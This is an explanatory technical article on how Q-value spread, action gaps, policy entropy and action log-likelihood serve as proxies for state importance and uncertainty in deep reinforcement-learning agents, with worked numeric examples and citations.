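# Q-value spread and action log-likelihood as uncertainty proxies for deep reinforcement-learning agents

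## What the two signals measure and what they do not

A deep reinforcement-learning agent yields Q-value spread and action log-likelihood at every step with almost no extra computation. Researchers use them to estimate how much the agent's next choice matters, and sometimes to estimate the agent's confidence in that choice. These properties differ, so a signal that tracks one can be a very poor measure of the other.

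### Agents, policies and Q-values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state s of its environment (in a video game, usually the picture on the screen), takes an action a, and receives a reward r, a number that may be positive, negative or zero. The environment then moves to a new state. Training aims at the largest total reward over time, and later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the total from step t onward is

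r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of its face value.

The policy π maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The Q-value, or action value, Q(s, a) is the predicted discounted reward from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards, so it evaluates a single departure from the policy. If the agent can recover from a mistake on the next step by following the policy, the mistake's Q-value will be nearly as high as that of the best action.

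*Agents Teaching Agents* (Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how agents instruct one another, describes two broad families of agents. A value-based agent learns to predict Q-values and takes the action with the highest one. A policy-gradient agent adjusts its policy directly, and that policy usually outputs a probability for each action. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network predicts the Q-values or represents the policy. A value-based agent therefore provides a Q-value for each action but no probabilities, while a policy-gradient agent provides probabilities but usually no Q-value for each action. Some agents provide both, such as those that Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) trained in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* with Soft Actor-Critic, a method that learns a policy and Q-values together.

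The Q-value spread of a state is the largest Q-value minus the smallest:

spread(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

The action log-likelihood is log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to an action (or of the density, where actions are continuous, like a steering angle). With a finite set of actions it is 0 for an action that the policy is certain to take, and it falls without limit as the probability shrinks. That is one number per action. For one number per state, a researcher can subtract the smallest log-likelihood from the largest, which gives the log-probability spread, or can average minus the log-likelihood over the policy's own actions, which gives the policy entropy:

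H(s) = − sum over a of π(a|s) · log π(a|s)

Entropy is high when the policy is close to random. With three actions and natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 to log 3, about 1.10. A policy with probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.11 and a log-probability spread of 4.58, while one with (0.34, 0.32, 0.34) has an entropy of 1.10 and a spread of 0.06. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) treats Q-value spread and log-likelihood spread as counterparts. It subtracts the smallest Q-value from the largest for APE-X, a value-based agent, and does the same with log-likelihoods for A3C, a policy-gradient agent.

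### Four questions

Someone supervising an agent may want to know four things about its current state. The first is state importance, which is how much the expected reward depends on which action the agent takes. The second is whether the agent prefers one action, which it can do even when that action is a bad choice. The third is the agent's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of experience and would shrink with more data, unlike the uncertainty of a die roll, which remains however many rolls one has seen. The fourth is danger, which here means that the agent can expect little reward even if it now does its best.

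The two quantities people most often confuse are importance and epistemic uncertainty. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) distinguishes them with two cases. A state may be new to the agent and still need no advice, if every plausible set of Q-values points to the same action. A familiar state can remain critical if a small change in what the agent has learned would lead it to choose a different action.

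### A worked example in Pong

In Pong each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Huang and colleagues used it in a user study because its critical moments are easy to identify. The agent's move matters a great deal when the ball has almost reached its paddle, but hardly at all while the ball is travelling towards the opponent. The numbers below are invented for a value-based agent, well trained on normal screens, that can move up, stay or move down and earns +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing it.

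| Situation | Q-values (up, stay, down) | Spread | Does the choice matter? | Does the agent prefer an action? | Does it have relevant experience? | Is the state bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball far away | 0.90, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.01 | Hardly | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Ball close | 0.90, −0.80, −0.85 | 1.75 | Yes | Up, strongly | Yes | No |
| Ball already missed | −0.95, −0.95, −0.96 | 0.01 | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
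| Corrupted screen | 0.7, −0.6, 0.1 | 1.3 | Depends on where the ball really is | Up | No | Unknown |

When the ball is far away, a Q-value spread of 0.01 correctly indicates that the choice of move matters little, since there is time to correct any move, and that the agent has almost no preference. It does not mean that the agent is unsure, because this agent has met the position thousands of times and has learned that the three moves are about equally good.

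With the ball close, the spread of 1.75 is most of the distance between winning the point and losing it. It correctly indicates importance and preference. It is also correct as a measure of confidence, but only because the example assumes good training, which the subtraction does not check. It would be misleading as a measure of danger, because the best available Q-value is 0.90, the same as when the ball was far away, and the agent is on course to win. A large spread means that a wrong action would lead to a much worse outcome, which can be true even when the agent is doing well.

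After the ball is missed, the spread returns to 0.01. This again correctly indicates that the choice of action matters little, because no paddle movement can save the point. But a monitor that treated a small spread as a sign of safety would rate this state the same as the calmest moment of the game. The danger shows in the highest Q-value, which has dropped from 0.90 to −0.95. The spread misses this drop because subtracting one Q-value from another cancels their overall level.

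On the corrupted screen the spread is 1.3, and the agent will move up, so the signal still describes its preference but little else. The network outputs three Q-values for any image of the right size, even though the agent has no experience of images like this one. An observer who reads the spread as confidence would therefore conclude that epistemic uncertainty is low when it is high. An observer who reads it as importance would be right if the real ball is close, but if the ball is far away the spread is a false positive (a high signal where the choice does not matter). Slightly different noise might have produced Q-values of (0.2, 0.2, 0.1), which would be a false negative with the ball close.

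Even as a measure of preference, the spread is rough. If the Q-value of "stay" in the close-ball state rose from −0.80 to 0.90, the spread would still be 1.75, although the agent would be indifferent between moving up and staying. The spread would reflect only that the third action is much worse than the other two.

Action probabilities directly measure a policy's preference among actions. They indicate which states are important only if training has made the policy strongly favor certain actions in those states and left it nearly random elsewhere, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Huang and colleagues point out that an agent trained only for reward can end up with an essentially deterministic policy, whose low entropy makes every state look critical. Such an agent might give "up" a probability of 0.98 when the ball is far away, even though "down" would work equally well.

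Even in familiar states, both signals measure importance only as the agent has learned it. Huang and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose policy treats three situations as critical for stopping: a red light, a pedestrian on a crosswalk and an empty crosswalk. Treating the empty crosswalk as critical is an error. If the car had instead failed to learn that a red light is critical, the spread would be small or the entropy high exactly where a passenger needs a warning. A policy can also recognise a critical state and choose the wrong action in it. Because an agent could have such hidden failings, Grushin and colleagues measure true criticality, the average loss of reward after several random actions in a row, without relying on the agent's own ranking of its actions.

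### One formula, two readings

A large Q-value spread, or a low policy entropy, is commonly taken to mean either that the choice matters or that the agent is confident. Under the first interpretation, a supervisor should step in when the spread is large, because much is at stake, but under the second, the supervisor should step in when the spread is small, because the agent is unsure.

According to *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), the difference between the largest and smallest Q-value in a state was first used to estimate confidence, in Clouse's doctoral thesis, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996). A learner there asked a teacher for advice whenever the difference between its own Q-values was small. Torrey and Taylor used the same difference to measure how important a state is. They studied a trained agent that teaches a beginner and can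 give advice only a fixed number of times, so it needs to save its advice for important states. They reasoned that the student's choice of action matters when some Q-values in a state are larger than others, but not when all are equal. They called the difference state importance, written I(s), and tested it in Pac-Man and Mountain Car.

Torrey and Taylor explained that they made the change because they computed I(s) from the teacher's fully learned Q-values, whereas Clouse's learner had only partly learned its Q-values. They judged that, for the teacher, I(s) indicates importance better than it indicates confidence.

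The Pong example shows why it matters whose Q-values are measured. Suppose a student starts with every Q-value at zero. When the ball is close, its values are (0, 0, 0) and its spread is 0, while a trained teacher's spread for the same screen is 1.75. The student's spread is zero only because it has no experience. After it has lost a few points by staying put, its values might be (0, −0.5, 0), with a spread of 0.5, and after long practice they approach the teacher's. Clouse's reading makes sense over this period because the spread grows with experience.

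When the ball is far away, the student's Q-values again start at (0, 0, 0) and finish training at (0.90, 0.89, 0.90). Its spread has grown only from 0 to 0.01, even though it has learned a great deal. A student's spread therefore depends on both how much the actions really differ and how much of that difference the student has discovered so far. A fully trained teacher has discovered most of the difference everywhere it has practised, so its spread varies from state to state mainly because the real difference does. The mixture also makes a student's spread a worse measure of confidence as training goes on, because a learner that asks for help whenever its spread is small will, by the end, ask mostly in states where no help could improve anything.

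Torrey and Taylor's agents computed Q-values as weighted sums of features, with starting weights that the experimenters chose. A deep network normally starts from random weights, so it gives different values to different actions even before training, and its Q-value spread need not be small early on.

*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) later used both readings in a single experiment, which compared rules for when a student playing Pac-Man should call its teacher. Under "Ask Important", the student called when its Q-value spread was above 50. Under "Ask Uncertain", which the paper credits to Clouse, it called when the spread was below 30. Amir and colleagues expected the student's judgement to be weak under any such rule because its Q-values are noisy. In their example, Pac-Man is close to both a ghost and a power pellet, which makes ghosts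 edible, so a wrong move may end the game and the right one may earn a large reward. A teacher's Q-values reflect the importance of this moment, but a student may not have enough experience for its own to do so.

Other measures track an agent's experience more directly. In *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Torrey and Taylor (2012) estimated an agent's confidence by counting how many times learning had changed a Q-value in a state, and their teacher gave no advice where its own count was zero. On the corrupted Pong screen, the count would be zero whatever the spread. Counting is easy when the agent keeps its Q-values in a table but hard when its states are images that almost never repeat. With neural networks, the common substitute is the variance across an ensemble, which measures how much several models disagree about the same action, according to Nuttall (2022)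 in *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*. This disagreement is a separate measurement from the spread within one network. If a second network, trained separately, gave the corrupted screen (−0.5, 0.6, 0.2), each network would have a spread above 1, which would suggest confidence, yet they would differ by 1.2 on the value of moving up. When the ball is far away, two well-trained networks would nearly agree, even though each would have a spread near zero. Da Silva and colleagues caution that estimating a learner's confidence accurately can be difficult with any measure.

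A trained agent monitored only through its own Q-values resembles Torrey and Taylor's teacher in states that its training covered well, and there it is reasonable to treat the spread as a measure of the state's importance. When the screen is corrupted, the agent is more like Clouse's learner, except that its spread may be large. One cannot tell from the spread alone which of these situations the agent is in.

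## Computing the signal from an agent's action values

Researchers have used at least five formulas to combine an agent's Q-values into a single number for a state. Most of them estimate how much expected return the agent would lose by making a particular kind of mistake. Because the kind of mistake differs between formulas, two formulas can rank the same pair of states in opposite orders.

### Five formulas

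The Q-value spread is the predicted loss if the agent takes the worst available action instead of the best. This is the right quantity if an adversary picks the action. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) use the spread as a fast proxy, but they chose not to use the worst action when measuring the actual loss from mistakes. The action an agent ranks lowest may be harmless, and the measurement would then understate how much the agent could lose.

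The best-minus-average gap is the predicted loss from a random action:

best-minus-average(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) · sum over a of Q(s, a)

where |A| is the number of actions. Huang and colleagues used this formula because they defined critical states as those in which acting randomly gives a much worse result than acting optimally. For an agent that has learned only one value per state, they suggest simulating each action for one step and using the value of the state it leads to. If the Q-values are accurate and the agent always takes its best action, the best-minus-average gap equals true criticality for a single random action.

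The top-two gap is the largest Q-value minus the second largest, so it is the estimated return the agent would lose by taking its second-best action. It also indicates how much the Q-values would have to change before the agent chose a different action. For this reason it is the main quantity in the theoretical literature, where it is called the "action gap".

The variance over actions is the average squared distance of the Q-values from their mean:

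variance(s) = (1/|A|) · sum over a of (Q(s, a) − mean Q)²

*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2020) uses the variance of a state's Q-values across actions, which does not correspond to any one mistake. The paper derives this measure from the variance of the total reward that follows a state. That total varies partly because the agent might choose different actions and partly because of chance afterwards. Subtracting the average variance that remains once the action is known leaves the variance of the Q-values, which excludes luck in the environment. In a maze divided by a column of cliffs with one safe cell in the middle, the variance after training was highest at that cell.

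Lastly, one can turn the Q-values into something like probabilities and take the spread of those. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to know when an attack on an agent would do the most damage. Some of their agents had no action probabilities, so they applied the softmax function:

p(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / sum over b of exp(Q(s, b)/T)

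The signal is the largest p minus the smallest, and the attacker strikes when it exceeds a threshold. The user sets the temperature, T, which is a constant. A low T exaggerates differences between Q-values, and a high T shrinks them. The signal always lies between 0 and 1, but it depends on T as much as on the agent, so its values may not be comparable across tasks.

### Twenty-one actions

Grushin and colleagues show how these formulas can differ, using an example agent with 21 actions. In state A, one action is worth 100 and the other twenty are worth −100. In state B, the actions are worth −100, −90, −80 and so on up to 100. Grushin and colleagues compare the variance with the average loss; the other figures below follow from the same values.

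| Formula | Mistake | State A | State B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value spread | Worst action | 200 | 200 | Tie |
| Best-minus-average gap | Random action | 190 | 100 | A |
| Top-two gap | Runner-up | 200 | 10 | A |
| Variance | None in particular | 1,814 | 3,667 | B |
| Softmax spread, T = 1 | Depends on T | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| Softmax spread, T = 100 | Depends on T | 0.23 | 0.09 | A |

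In state A, any departure from the best action costs 200. In state B, many departures cost little, and a random action loses 100 on average. Most people would call A the more important state, yet the variance for B is twice as large. This happens because twenty of the 21 values in A are identical and therefore lie close to the mean. Grushin and colleagues used the example to reject variance as a definition of true criticality. (They put the loss in state A at 200, which counts only the twenty other actions. A random choice can also land on the best action, which brings the average down to 190.)

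The spread is the same in states A and B because it uses only the highest and lowest action values. The softmax with T = 1 doesn't separate the two states either. It gives the best action a probability of almost 1 in both, because even the 10-point lead in state B is large compared with T.

Variance also fails to distinguish a state in which only one action is good from a state in which only one action is bad, and so does the spread. Suppose state A is reversed, so that twenty actions are worth 100 and one is worth −100. The variance is still 1,814 and the spread is still 200, but a random action now loses only 9.5 on average, and the top-two gap is zero.

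### One absurd action

The reverse case is common in practice. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car on a straight road with no traffic. The state seems to require no particular care, but suddenly turning the wheel could send the car into a wall. Such an action is available almost everywhere on the road, so the Q-value spread will be large in almost every state there.

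Spielberg and Azaria point out that the variance might still be low, since most actions, such as changing speed or turning the wheel slightly, make no real difference. That depends on how bad the crash is. In an invented example with ten actions, nine are worth 10 on the empty road and jerking the wheel is worth −90. Behind a car that has just braked, braking is worth 10 and the other nine actions are worth −40. The spread is 100 on the empty road and 50 behind the braking car, and the variance is 900 and 225, so both formulas rank the empty road higher. The best-minus-average gap is 10 on the empty road and 45 behind the braking car, and the top-two gap is 0 and 50, so both gaps rank the braking car higher, as a passenger would want.

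One can detect this problem by recording which action has the lowest Q-value in each state. If the spread is high in nearly every state and the same action nearly always has the lowest Q-value, the signal mostly reflects that action.

As a remedy, Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it when computing the variance. If the driver jerks the wheel once in a thousand decisions, the variance on the empty road drops from 900 to about 10. Importance then depends on the policy as well as the state. In their example, a chance to attempt a three-point shot is less critical for a novice basketball player, who will probably miss, than for a professional.

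This remedy has a serious drawback when the agent is competent. A policy that always brakes in time gives the other nine actions no weight, so the weighted variance is zero when the agent is behind the braking car. The signal therefore disappears in states where the agent has learned that one action is essential. If the concern is a fault that the policy would not produce, such as a jammed control, the best-minus-average gap is safer because it weights all actions equally. The top-two gap can also miss such states. If the agent had two equally good ways to brake, that gap would be zero even though the other eight actions led to a crash.

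### Spread that comes from noise

Q-values are estimates, and their errors alone can produce a spread. Suppose all actions in a state are truly equal, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The correct value of every gap is then zero, but the expected values are these:

| Number of actions | Q-value spread | Best-minus-average gap | Top-two gap |
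|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7s | 0.85s | 0.85s |
| 18 | 3.6s | 1.8s | 0.47s |

The spread grows with the number of actions because more draws make extreme values more likely. Atari games, a standard test for these agents, need between 3 and 18 actions, but some experimenters give the agent all 18 in every game. In a game that needs only three, this would roughly double the false spread. The gap between the top two values tends to shrink as the number of actions grows.

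A real network's errors are not independent. An error that raises every action's value equally cancels in the subtraction, so s should represent only the part of the error that differs between actions. The figures still give a rough idea of the size of the problem. If s is 0.1 and there are 18 actions, the expected spread is 0.36 even when all the actions have the same true value.

This problem shows up as a spread that stays well above zero in states where the choice of action cannot matter, such as after the ball has passed the paddle in Pong. The typical spread in those states gives a floor, and only spreads clearly above it deserve attention. Some noise is easier to remove. Grushin and colleagues note that the software they used for APE-X adds noise even after training, so the same screen can produce slightly different Q-values each time. Averaging repeated evaluations removes that variation,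 but not the errors the network has learned.

Noise also makes agents overestimate the largest Q-value, because the largest of several unbiased estimates is too high on average, by 0.85s with three equal actions and by 1.8s with 18. Q-learning, the usual training method for value-based agents, trains each Q-value towards the reward plus the discounted largest Q-value of the next state, and so passes the error back to earlier states. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, observe that this bias is strongest when Q-values lie close together. An action that leads to a state with many similarly valued options is therefore overestimated more than one that leads to a state with a single clear choice, which changes the gap between their Q-values.

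Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, reduces the bias by choosing the best action with one set of estimates and evaluating it with another. The same idea can correct the spread. One network picks the best and worst actions, and a second, separately trained network supplies the two values to subtract. When the true values are equal and the two networks' errors are independent, the expected spread is zero.

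### Frequent, cheap mistakes

When two actions have similar values, a small estimation error can make the agent choose the wrong one, but it loses little value by doing so. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes this trade-off, in which a larger gap between the values makes a wrong choice less likely but increases the loss when it happens. The effect is easy to calculate for two actions whose value estimates have independent normal errors, each with standard deviation s.

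| True gap | Chance of choosing the worse action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1s | 47% | 0.05s |
| 1s | 24% | 0.24s |
| 2s | 8% | 0.16s |
| 4s | 0.2% | 0.01s |

The expected loss is greatest when the gap is about as large as the noise. At smaller gaps the agent is often wrong but loses little, and at larger gaps it is seldom wrong. A supervisor who looks only for small gaps will therefore find many mistakes that do not matter, and looking only for large gaps will mostly turn up correct choices. Large gaps may still be the right ones to watch if the danger comes from outside the agent, because the table covers only errors in the agent's own estimates.

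Farahmand, in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), used the trade-off to explain why agents often perform almost optimally even though their Q-values are far from correct. Let e be the largest error in any Q-value. The agent can choose wrongly only where the true gap is at most 2e, because one estimate can be too low by e and the other too high by e. A wrong choice therefore loses at most 2e. Suppose the share of states with a gap below a small x shrinks at least as fast as x^ζ. Farahmand's bound on the lost performance is then of order e^(1+ζ), the product of the loss from a wrong choice (of order e) and the share of states where one is possible (of order e^ζ). When small gaps are rare enough that ζ = 1, halving the error in the Q-values cuts the bound to a quarter.

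*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to agents that learn one value per state and score actions with a separate reward model. In one of its constructions, two actions differ in value by a known amount, and only the reward model contains an error. That error makes the agent choose the worse action even though its learned state values are exact. An accurate value network therefore does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the gap between action values.

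During training, an agent's highest-valued action often switches between actions with close Q-values. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, counted the states in which the action with the highest Q-value changed after a single training update. On Atari games the average was about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a deep network trained with double Q-learning, and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with memory. They also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the highest-valued action in 10% of states. The median estimate was 1,000, but the measured number was about one. In Pong, where the trained policy was arguably optimal, the highest-valued action still changed in about 5% of states at each update late in training.

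Changes at that rate would ruin an agent if they greatly reduced its reward, so most of them must involve small losses or last only briefly. Small gaps between action values are part of the explanation, since the changes became much rarer when Schaul and colleagues used a training rule that enlarges the gaps. But most changes were between buttons with different effects, and they continued when the researchers stopped the training data from shifting. They fell sharply only when a linear function replaced the deep network, which suggests that they arise because an update on one batch of screens alters the network's output on others. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn* (2024) describes how such changes accumulate as unintended changes in the values alter the policy, which in turn affects later updates to the values.

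A single saved copy of the network is a poor basis for the gap between the top two Q-values, because the best action and the runner-up may swap places a few updates later. Computing the gap on several copies saved close together shows whether its size and the best action are stable.

### One wrong step, then recovery

A Q-value evaluates a single departure from the policy, so even a perfect one leaves out the loss from repeating a mistake. Bellemare and colleagues give the example of an agent that repeatedly decides whether to eat cake. Eating gives a reward of 1 and has a 50% chance of leading to a permanently bad state, and abstaining gives no reward. They set the value of the bad state so that eating once is worse than abstaining by a small amount ε, which makes the top-two gap ε. But an agent that wrongly prefers cake will prefer it again the next time, and the value of always eating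 is −ε/(1 − γ/2). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the loss from always eating is about twice the gap.

The factor is only two because the agent soon ends up in the bad state. More generally, if a wrong action reduces the return by ε each time and the agent returns to the same decision with probability p, the total loss is ε/(1 − γp). At p = 0.99 and γ = 0.99, the loss from a persistent error is about 50 times the gap. The Q-value spread therefore understates importance wherever a fault is likely to repeat, as with a sticking brake or a misread sign. Measuring the loss after several wrong actions in a row avoids this underestimate.

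The problem becomes worse as an agent makes decisions more often. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, consider an agent that acts every δt seconds. During one step an action can earn a reward proportional to δt and can move the world by a distance proportional to δt. If neighbouring states have similar values, every action then leads to almost the same place:

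Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt)

Here V(s) is the value of following the policy from s, and O(δt) is a term that shrinks at least in proportion to δt. Going from 10 decisions a second to 50 will shrink the spread to roughly a fifth, even though the danger to the car or robot is unchanged. In the limit of continuous time, all the Q-values in a state are equal, so they can't be used to tell which action is best. Tallec and colleagues credit Baird with identifying this collapse in 1994.

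A single short action can still matter a great deal where a tiny change of position leads to a very different future, as at the edge of a cliff, because the value jumps between neighbouring states. At high decision rates, the spread therefore tends to be large at these edges but small during the longer approach, when the agent could have turned away.

Baird's remedy was to rescale the difference:

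A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/δt

This quantity, a rescaled advantage, keeps a meaningful size as δt shrinks. Dividing a spread that has already been computed by δt makes agents with different decision rates comparable, but it magnifies the estimation errors by the same factor, so the ranking of actions is no more reliable. To improve the ranking, the agent has to learn A directly. Tallec and colleagues trained one network for V and another for A, and compared the method with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on five simulated control tasks. DDPG performed worse with shorter steps on two walking and running tasks. Their method was fairly stable on three of the five tasks. Noise hid any pattern on a fourth, and results on the fifth still varied with the step length.

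### Thresholds that do not transfer

Q-values are in units of reward, so thresholds depend on the scoring system. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the spread and the two gaps become 10 times larger and the variance 100 times larger. The Pac-Man threshold of 50 that Amir and colleagues chose would never trigger in Pong, where a point is worth 1. The spread can also differ between games when the algorithm is the same. The smoothing widths that Grushin and colleagues report for APE-X imply a standard deviation for the spread of about 0.4 in Pong and about 0.09 in Beamrider, a shooting game, so a spread of 0.5 would be unremarkable in Pong but extreme in Beamrider.

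Many Atari agents train on rewards clipped to a narrow range, usually −1 to 1. In the experiments of Schaul and colleagues, DoubleDQN used clipped rewards, while R2D2 used the full rewards. With clipping, missing a 10-point target and missing a 1,000-point target produce the same spread, and no threshold can recover the difference. Recovering it would require training a separate value network on the full rewards for the same policy.

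The spread in Q-values also depends on the training rule. Advantage learning, another of Baird's ideas, lowers the value of every action except the best at each update. Bellemare and colleagues write the new target as the usual one minus α·(V(s) − Q(s, a)), where α is a constant between 0 and 1. If the agent can store its values exactly, the best Q-value is unchanged in the end, and every other action ends up 1/(1 − α) times as far below it. With α = 0.9, all the gaps are ten times larger. The larger gaps are meant to protect the agent's choices from estimation error, and they do so fairly well. The agent scored significantly higher than an ordinary deep Q-network on 37 of 60 Atari games and lower on one. But the Q-values of the other actions no longer predict reward, so a spread of 5 does not mean that the choice of action changes the expected reward by 5 points.

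*Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) shows how much the learning rule can change the action gap. In a small chain of states, the ordinary rule and advantage learning both reached the optimal policy, but the average gap was 1.65 with the ordinary rule and 163.33 with advantage learning. Someone who compared the two agents by their gaps would conclude that one faced decisions about 100 times as important, even though the task and the behaviour were the same.

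A practical solution is to set the threshold by rank. Karino and colleagues treated the top 10% of recently visited states as critical and updated the cut-off every 1,000 steps. The threshold then doesn't depend on the scale of the Q-values, and it adapts as they change during training. But this method flags 10% of states in any task, whether or not that many matter, so it can rank moments within one agent's experience but cannot be used to compare how much danger different agents are in.

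### Continuous actions

A steering angle or a motor force can take any value in a range, so there is no finite list of Q-values to subtract. Huang and colleagues suggest discretising the actions by evaluating the Q-function at a fixed set of points, then applying the usual formula. This is simple for one steering wheel, but a robot with six motors has 15,625 combinations even with only five settings per motor.

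Karino and colleagues instead drew 1,000 random actions from the whole range and computed the variance of their Q-values. They tested this on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, where the signal identified moments when the robot had to push off with one leg while swinging the other forward.

Random sampling suits the variance better than the spread, because the highest and lowest sampled values move further apart as the sample grows, while the variance has no such trend. If the Q-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected spread would be 0.82 with ten samples and 0.998 with a thousand. Taking the best value from the policy's recommended action helps, since a random sample will usually miss that action.

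The signal also depends on the range of allowed actions. Widening the range adds more extreme movements, which can raise every signal, as the jerked steering wheel did on the empty road. The agent has probably tried few of these movements, so their Q-values are also the least reliable. Sampling only near the recommended action avoids most of these problems, but the signal then measures only the harm from small slips.

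## Computing the signal from a policy's action probabilities

The formulas above do not apply to a policy-gradient agent that provides only action probabilities. These probabilities reflect how strongly training has pushed the policy towards each action. That depends on how much the choice of action matters in a given state, but also on the length of training, chance variation in early samples and any entropy bonus. The probabilities contain the same information as the Q-values under one training method, but not under the most common ones.

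### Four readings of one distribution

The simplest signal is the log-likelihood of the action the agent has just chosen. It depends on which action is sampled, so it can vary while the state stays the same. A policy with probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) usually produces a log-likelihood of −0.02, but once in fifty visits it picks one of the other two actions, and the log-likelihood drops to −4.6.

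A second measure is the largest action probability minus the smallest, which lies between 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues used it to time their attacks. Grushin and colleagues took the logarithms of the probabilities before subtracting, which gives the log-probability spread. A policy network normally computes one unrestricted score per action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The log-probability spread equals the largest logit minus the smallest, so it has no upper limit. Computing the spread from the logits is best because a very small probability can round to zero, which makes its logarithm infinite.

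The remaining measure is the policy's entropy. Huang and colleagues treated a state as critical when the policy's entropy in that state was below a threshold. Dividing the entropy by log |A|, its maximum for |A| actions, normalises it to between 0 and 1.

These readings can disagree about the same policies:

| Policy | Log-likelihood of likeliest action | Probability difference | Log-probability spread | Entropy | Normalised entropy |
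|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | −0.02 | 0.97 | 4.6 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| (0.98, 0.0199, 0.0001) | −0.02 | 0.98 | 9.2 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) | −0.71 | 0.47 | 3.2 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The policies in the top two rows behave almost identically, and three of the four readings barely differ between them. The log-probability spread doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2, only because the probability of the third action falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

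That extra 4.6 comes from an action that the agent almost never tries, so it rests on little recent experience. It may also be out of date. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a gradient formula in which the expected update to an action's logit is proportional to the action's current probability, so learning about an action nearly stops once the policy has abandoned it. The drop from 0.01 to 0.0001 might reflect a real disaster early in training, a few unlucky samples, or a side effect of updates on other states. Raising every probability below 0.01 to 0.01 before taking logarithms limits this problem. Both policies then have a spread of 4.6, but no state can score higher than that.

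The third policy shows a different weakness of entropy. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle equally well by swerving left or right, but will crash if it goes straight. A good policy splits its probability between the two swerves, so its normalised entropy is 0.71, which suggests that the state is unimportant. The log-probability spread, however, is 3.2, because the policy gives going straight a much lower probability than either swerve.

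Neither the log-probability spread nor the normalised entropy is exactly comparable between tasks with different numbers of actions. If a policy gives its best action a probability of 0.98 and divides the rest evenly, the log-probability spread is 4.6 with three actions and 6.7 with eighteen, while the normalised entropy falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

### When probabilities track value

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent earns a bonus for acting randomly. Each step adds α·H(s) to the reward, where H(s) is the policy entropy and the temperature α sets how much randomness is worth. Within one state, the agent then does best with the probabilities that maximise

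sum over a of π(a|s) · Q(s, a) + α · H(s)

Moving a little probability towards an action gains that action's Q-value but changes the entropy. The net gain per unit of probability is Q(s, a) − α·log π(a|s), apart from a constant. At the optimum this quantity must be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one action to another. Calling the common value V(s) and rearranging gives

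log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α

V(s) is the value of the state, including the entropy bonus. It cancels when one log-likelihood is subtracted from another, so

log-probability spread = Q-value spread / α

A value gap of 0.2 produces a log-probability spread of 4 nats (natural-log units) at temperature α = 0.05 and 1 nat at α = 0.2. With two actions, those spreads are odds of 55 to 1 and 2.7 to 1. Multiplying the spread by α recovers the gap in units of reward, and agents with different temperatures can be compared only after this conversion. Some versions of Soft Actor-Critic adjust α during training, so a fixed threshold in nats can correspond to different value gaps in different saved copies of the same agent.

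At α = 0.2, the Q-values in the Pong example would give a log-probability spread of 8.75 nats when the ball is close and 0.05 nats when it is far away or already past the paddle. Like the Q-value spread, this signal therefore does not distinguish a safe state from one where the point is already lost.

Policy-gradient training can lead to a similar identity. O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, studied an update that adds an entropy bonus to keep the policy from becoming deterministic. They looked for the point at which this update no longer changes the policy, and found that there

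log π(a|s) = A(s, a)/α − H(s)

where the advantage A(s, a) is the Q-value of an action minus the policy's average Q-value in that state. Subtracting two log-likelihoods again leaves a difference in Q-values divided by α. The derivation assumes exact Q-values and a table with a separate entry for every state and action. For neural networks, O'Donoghue and colleagues expect the relation to hold only approximately, and only if the network can represent the policy well.

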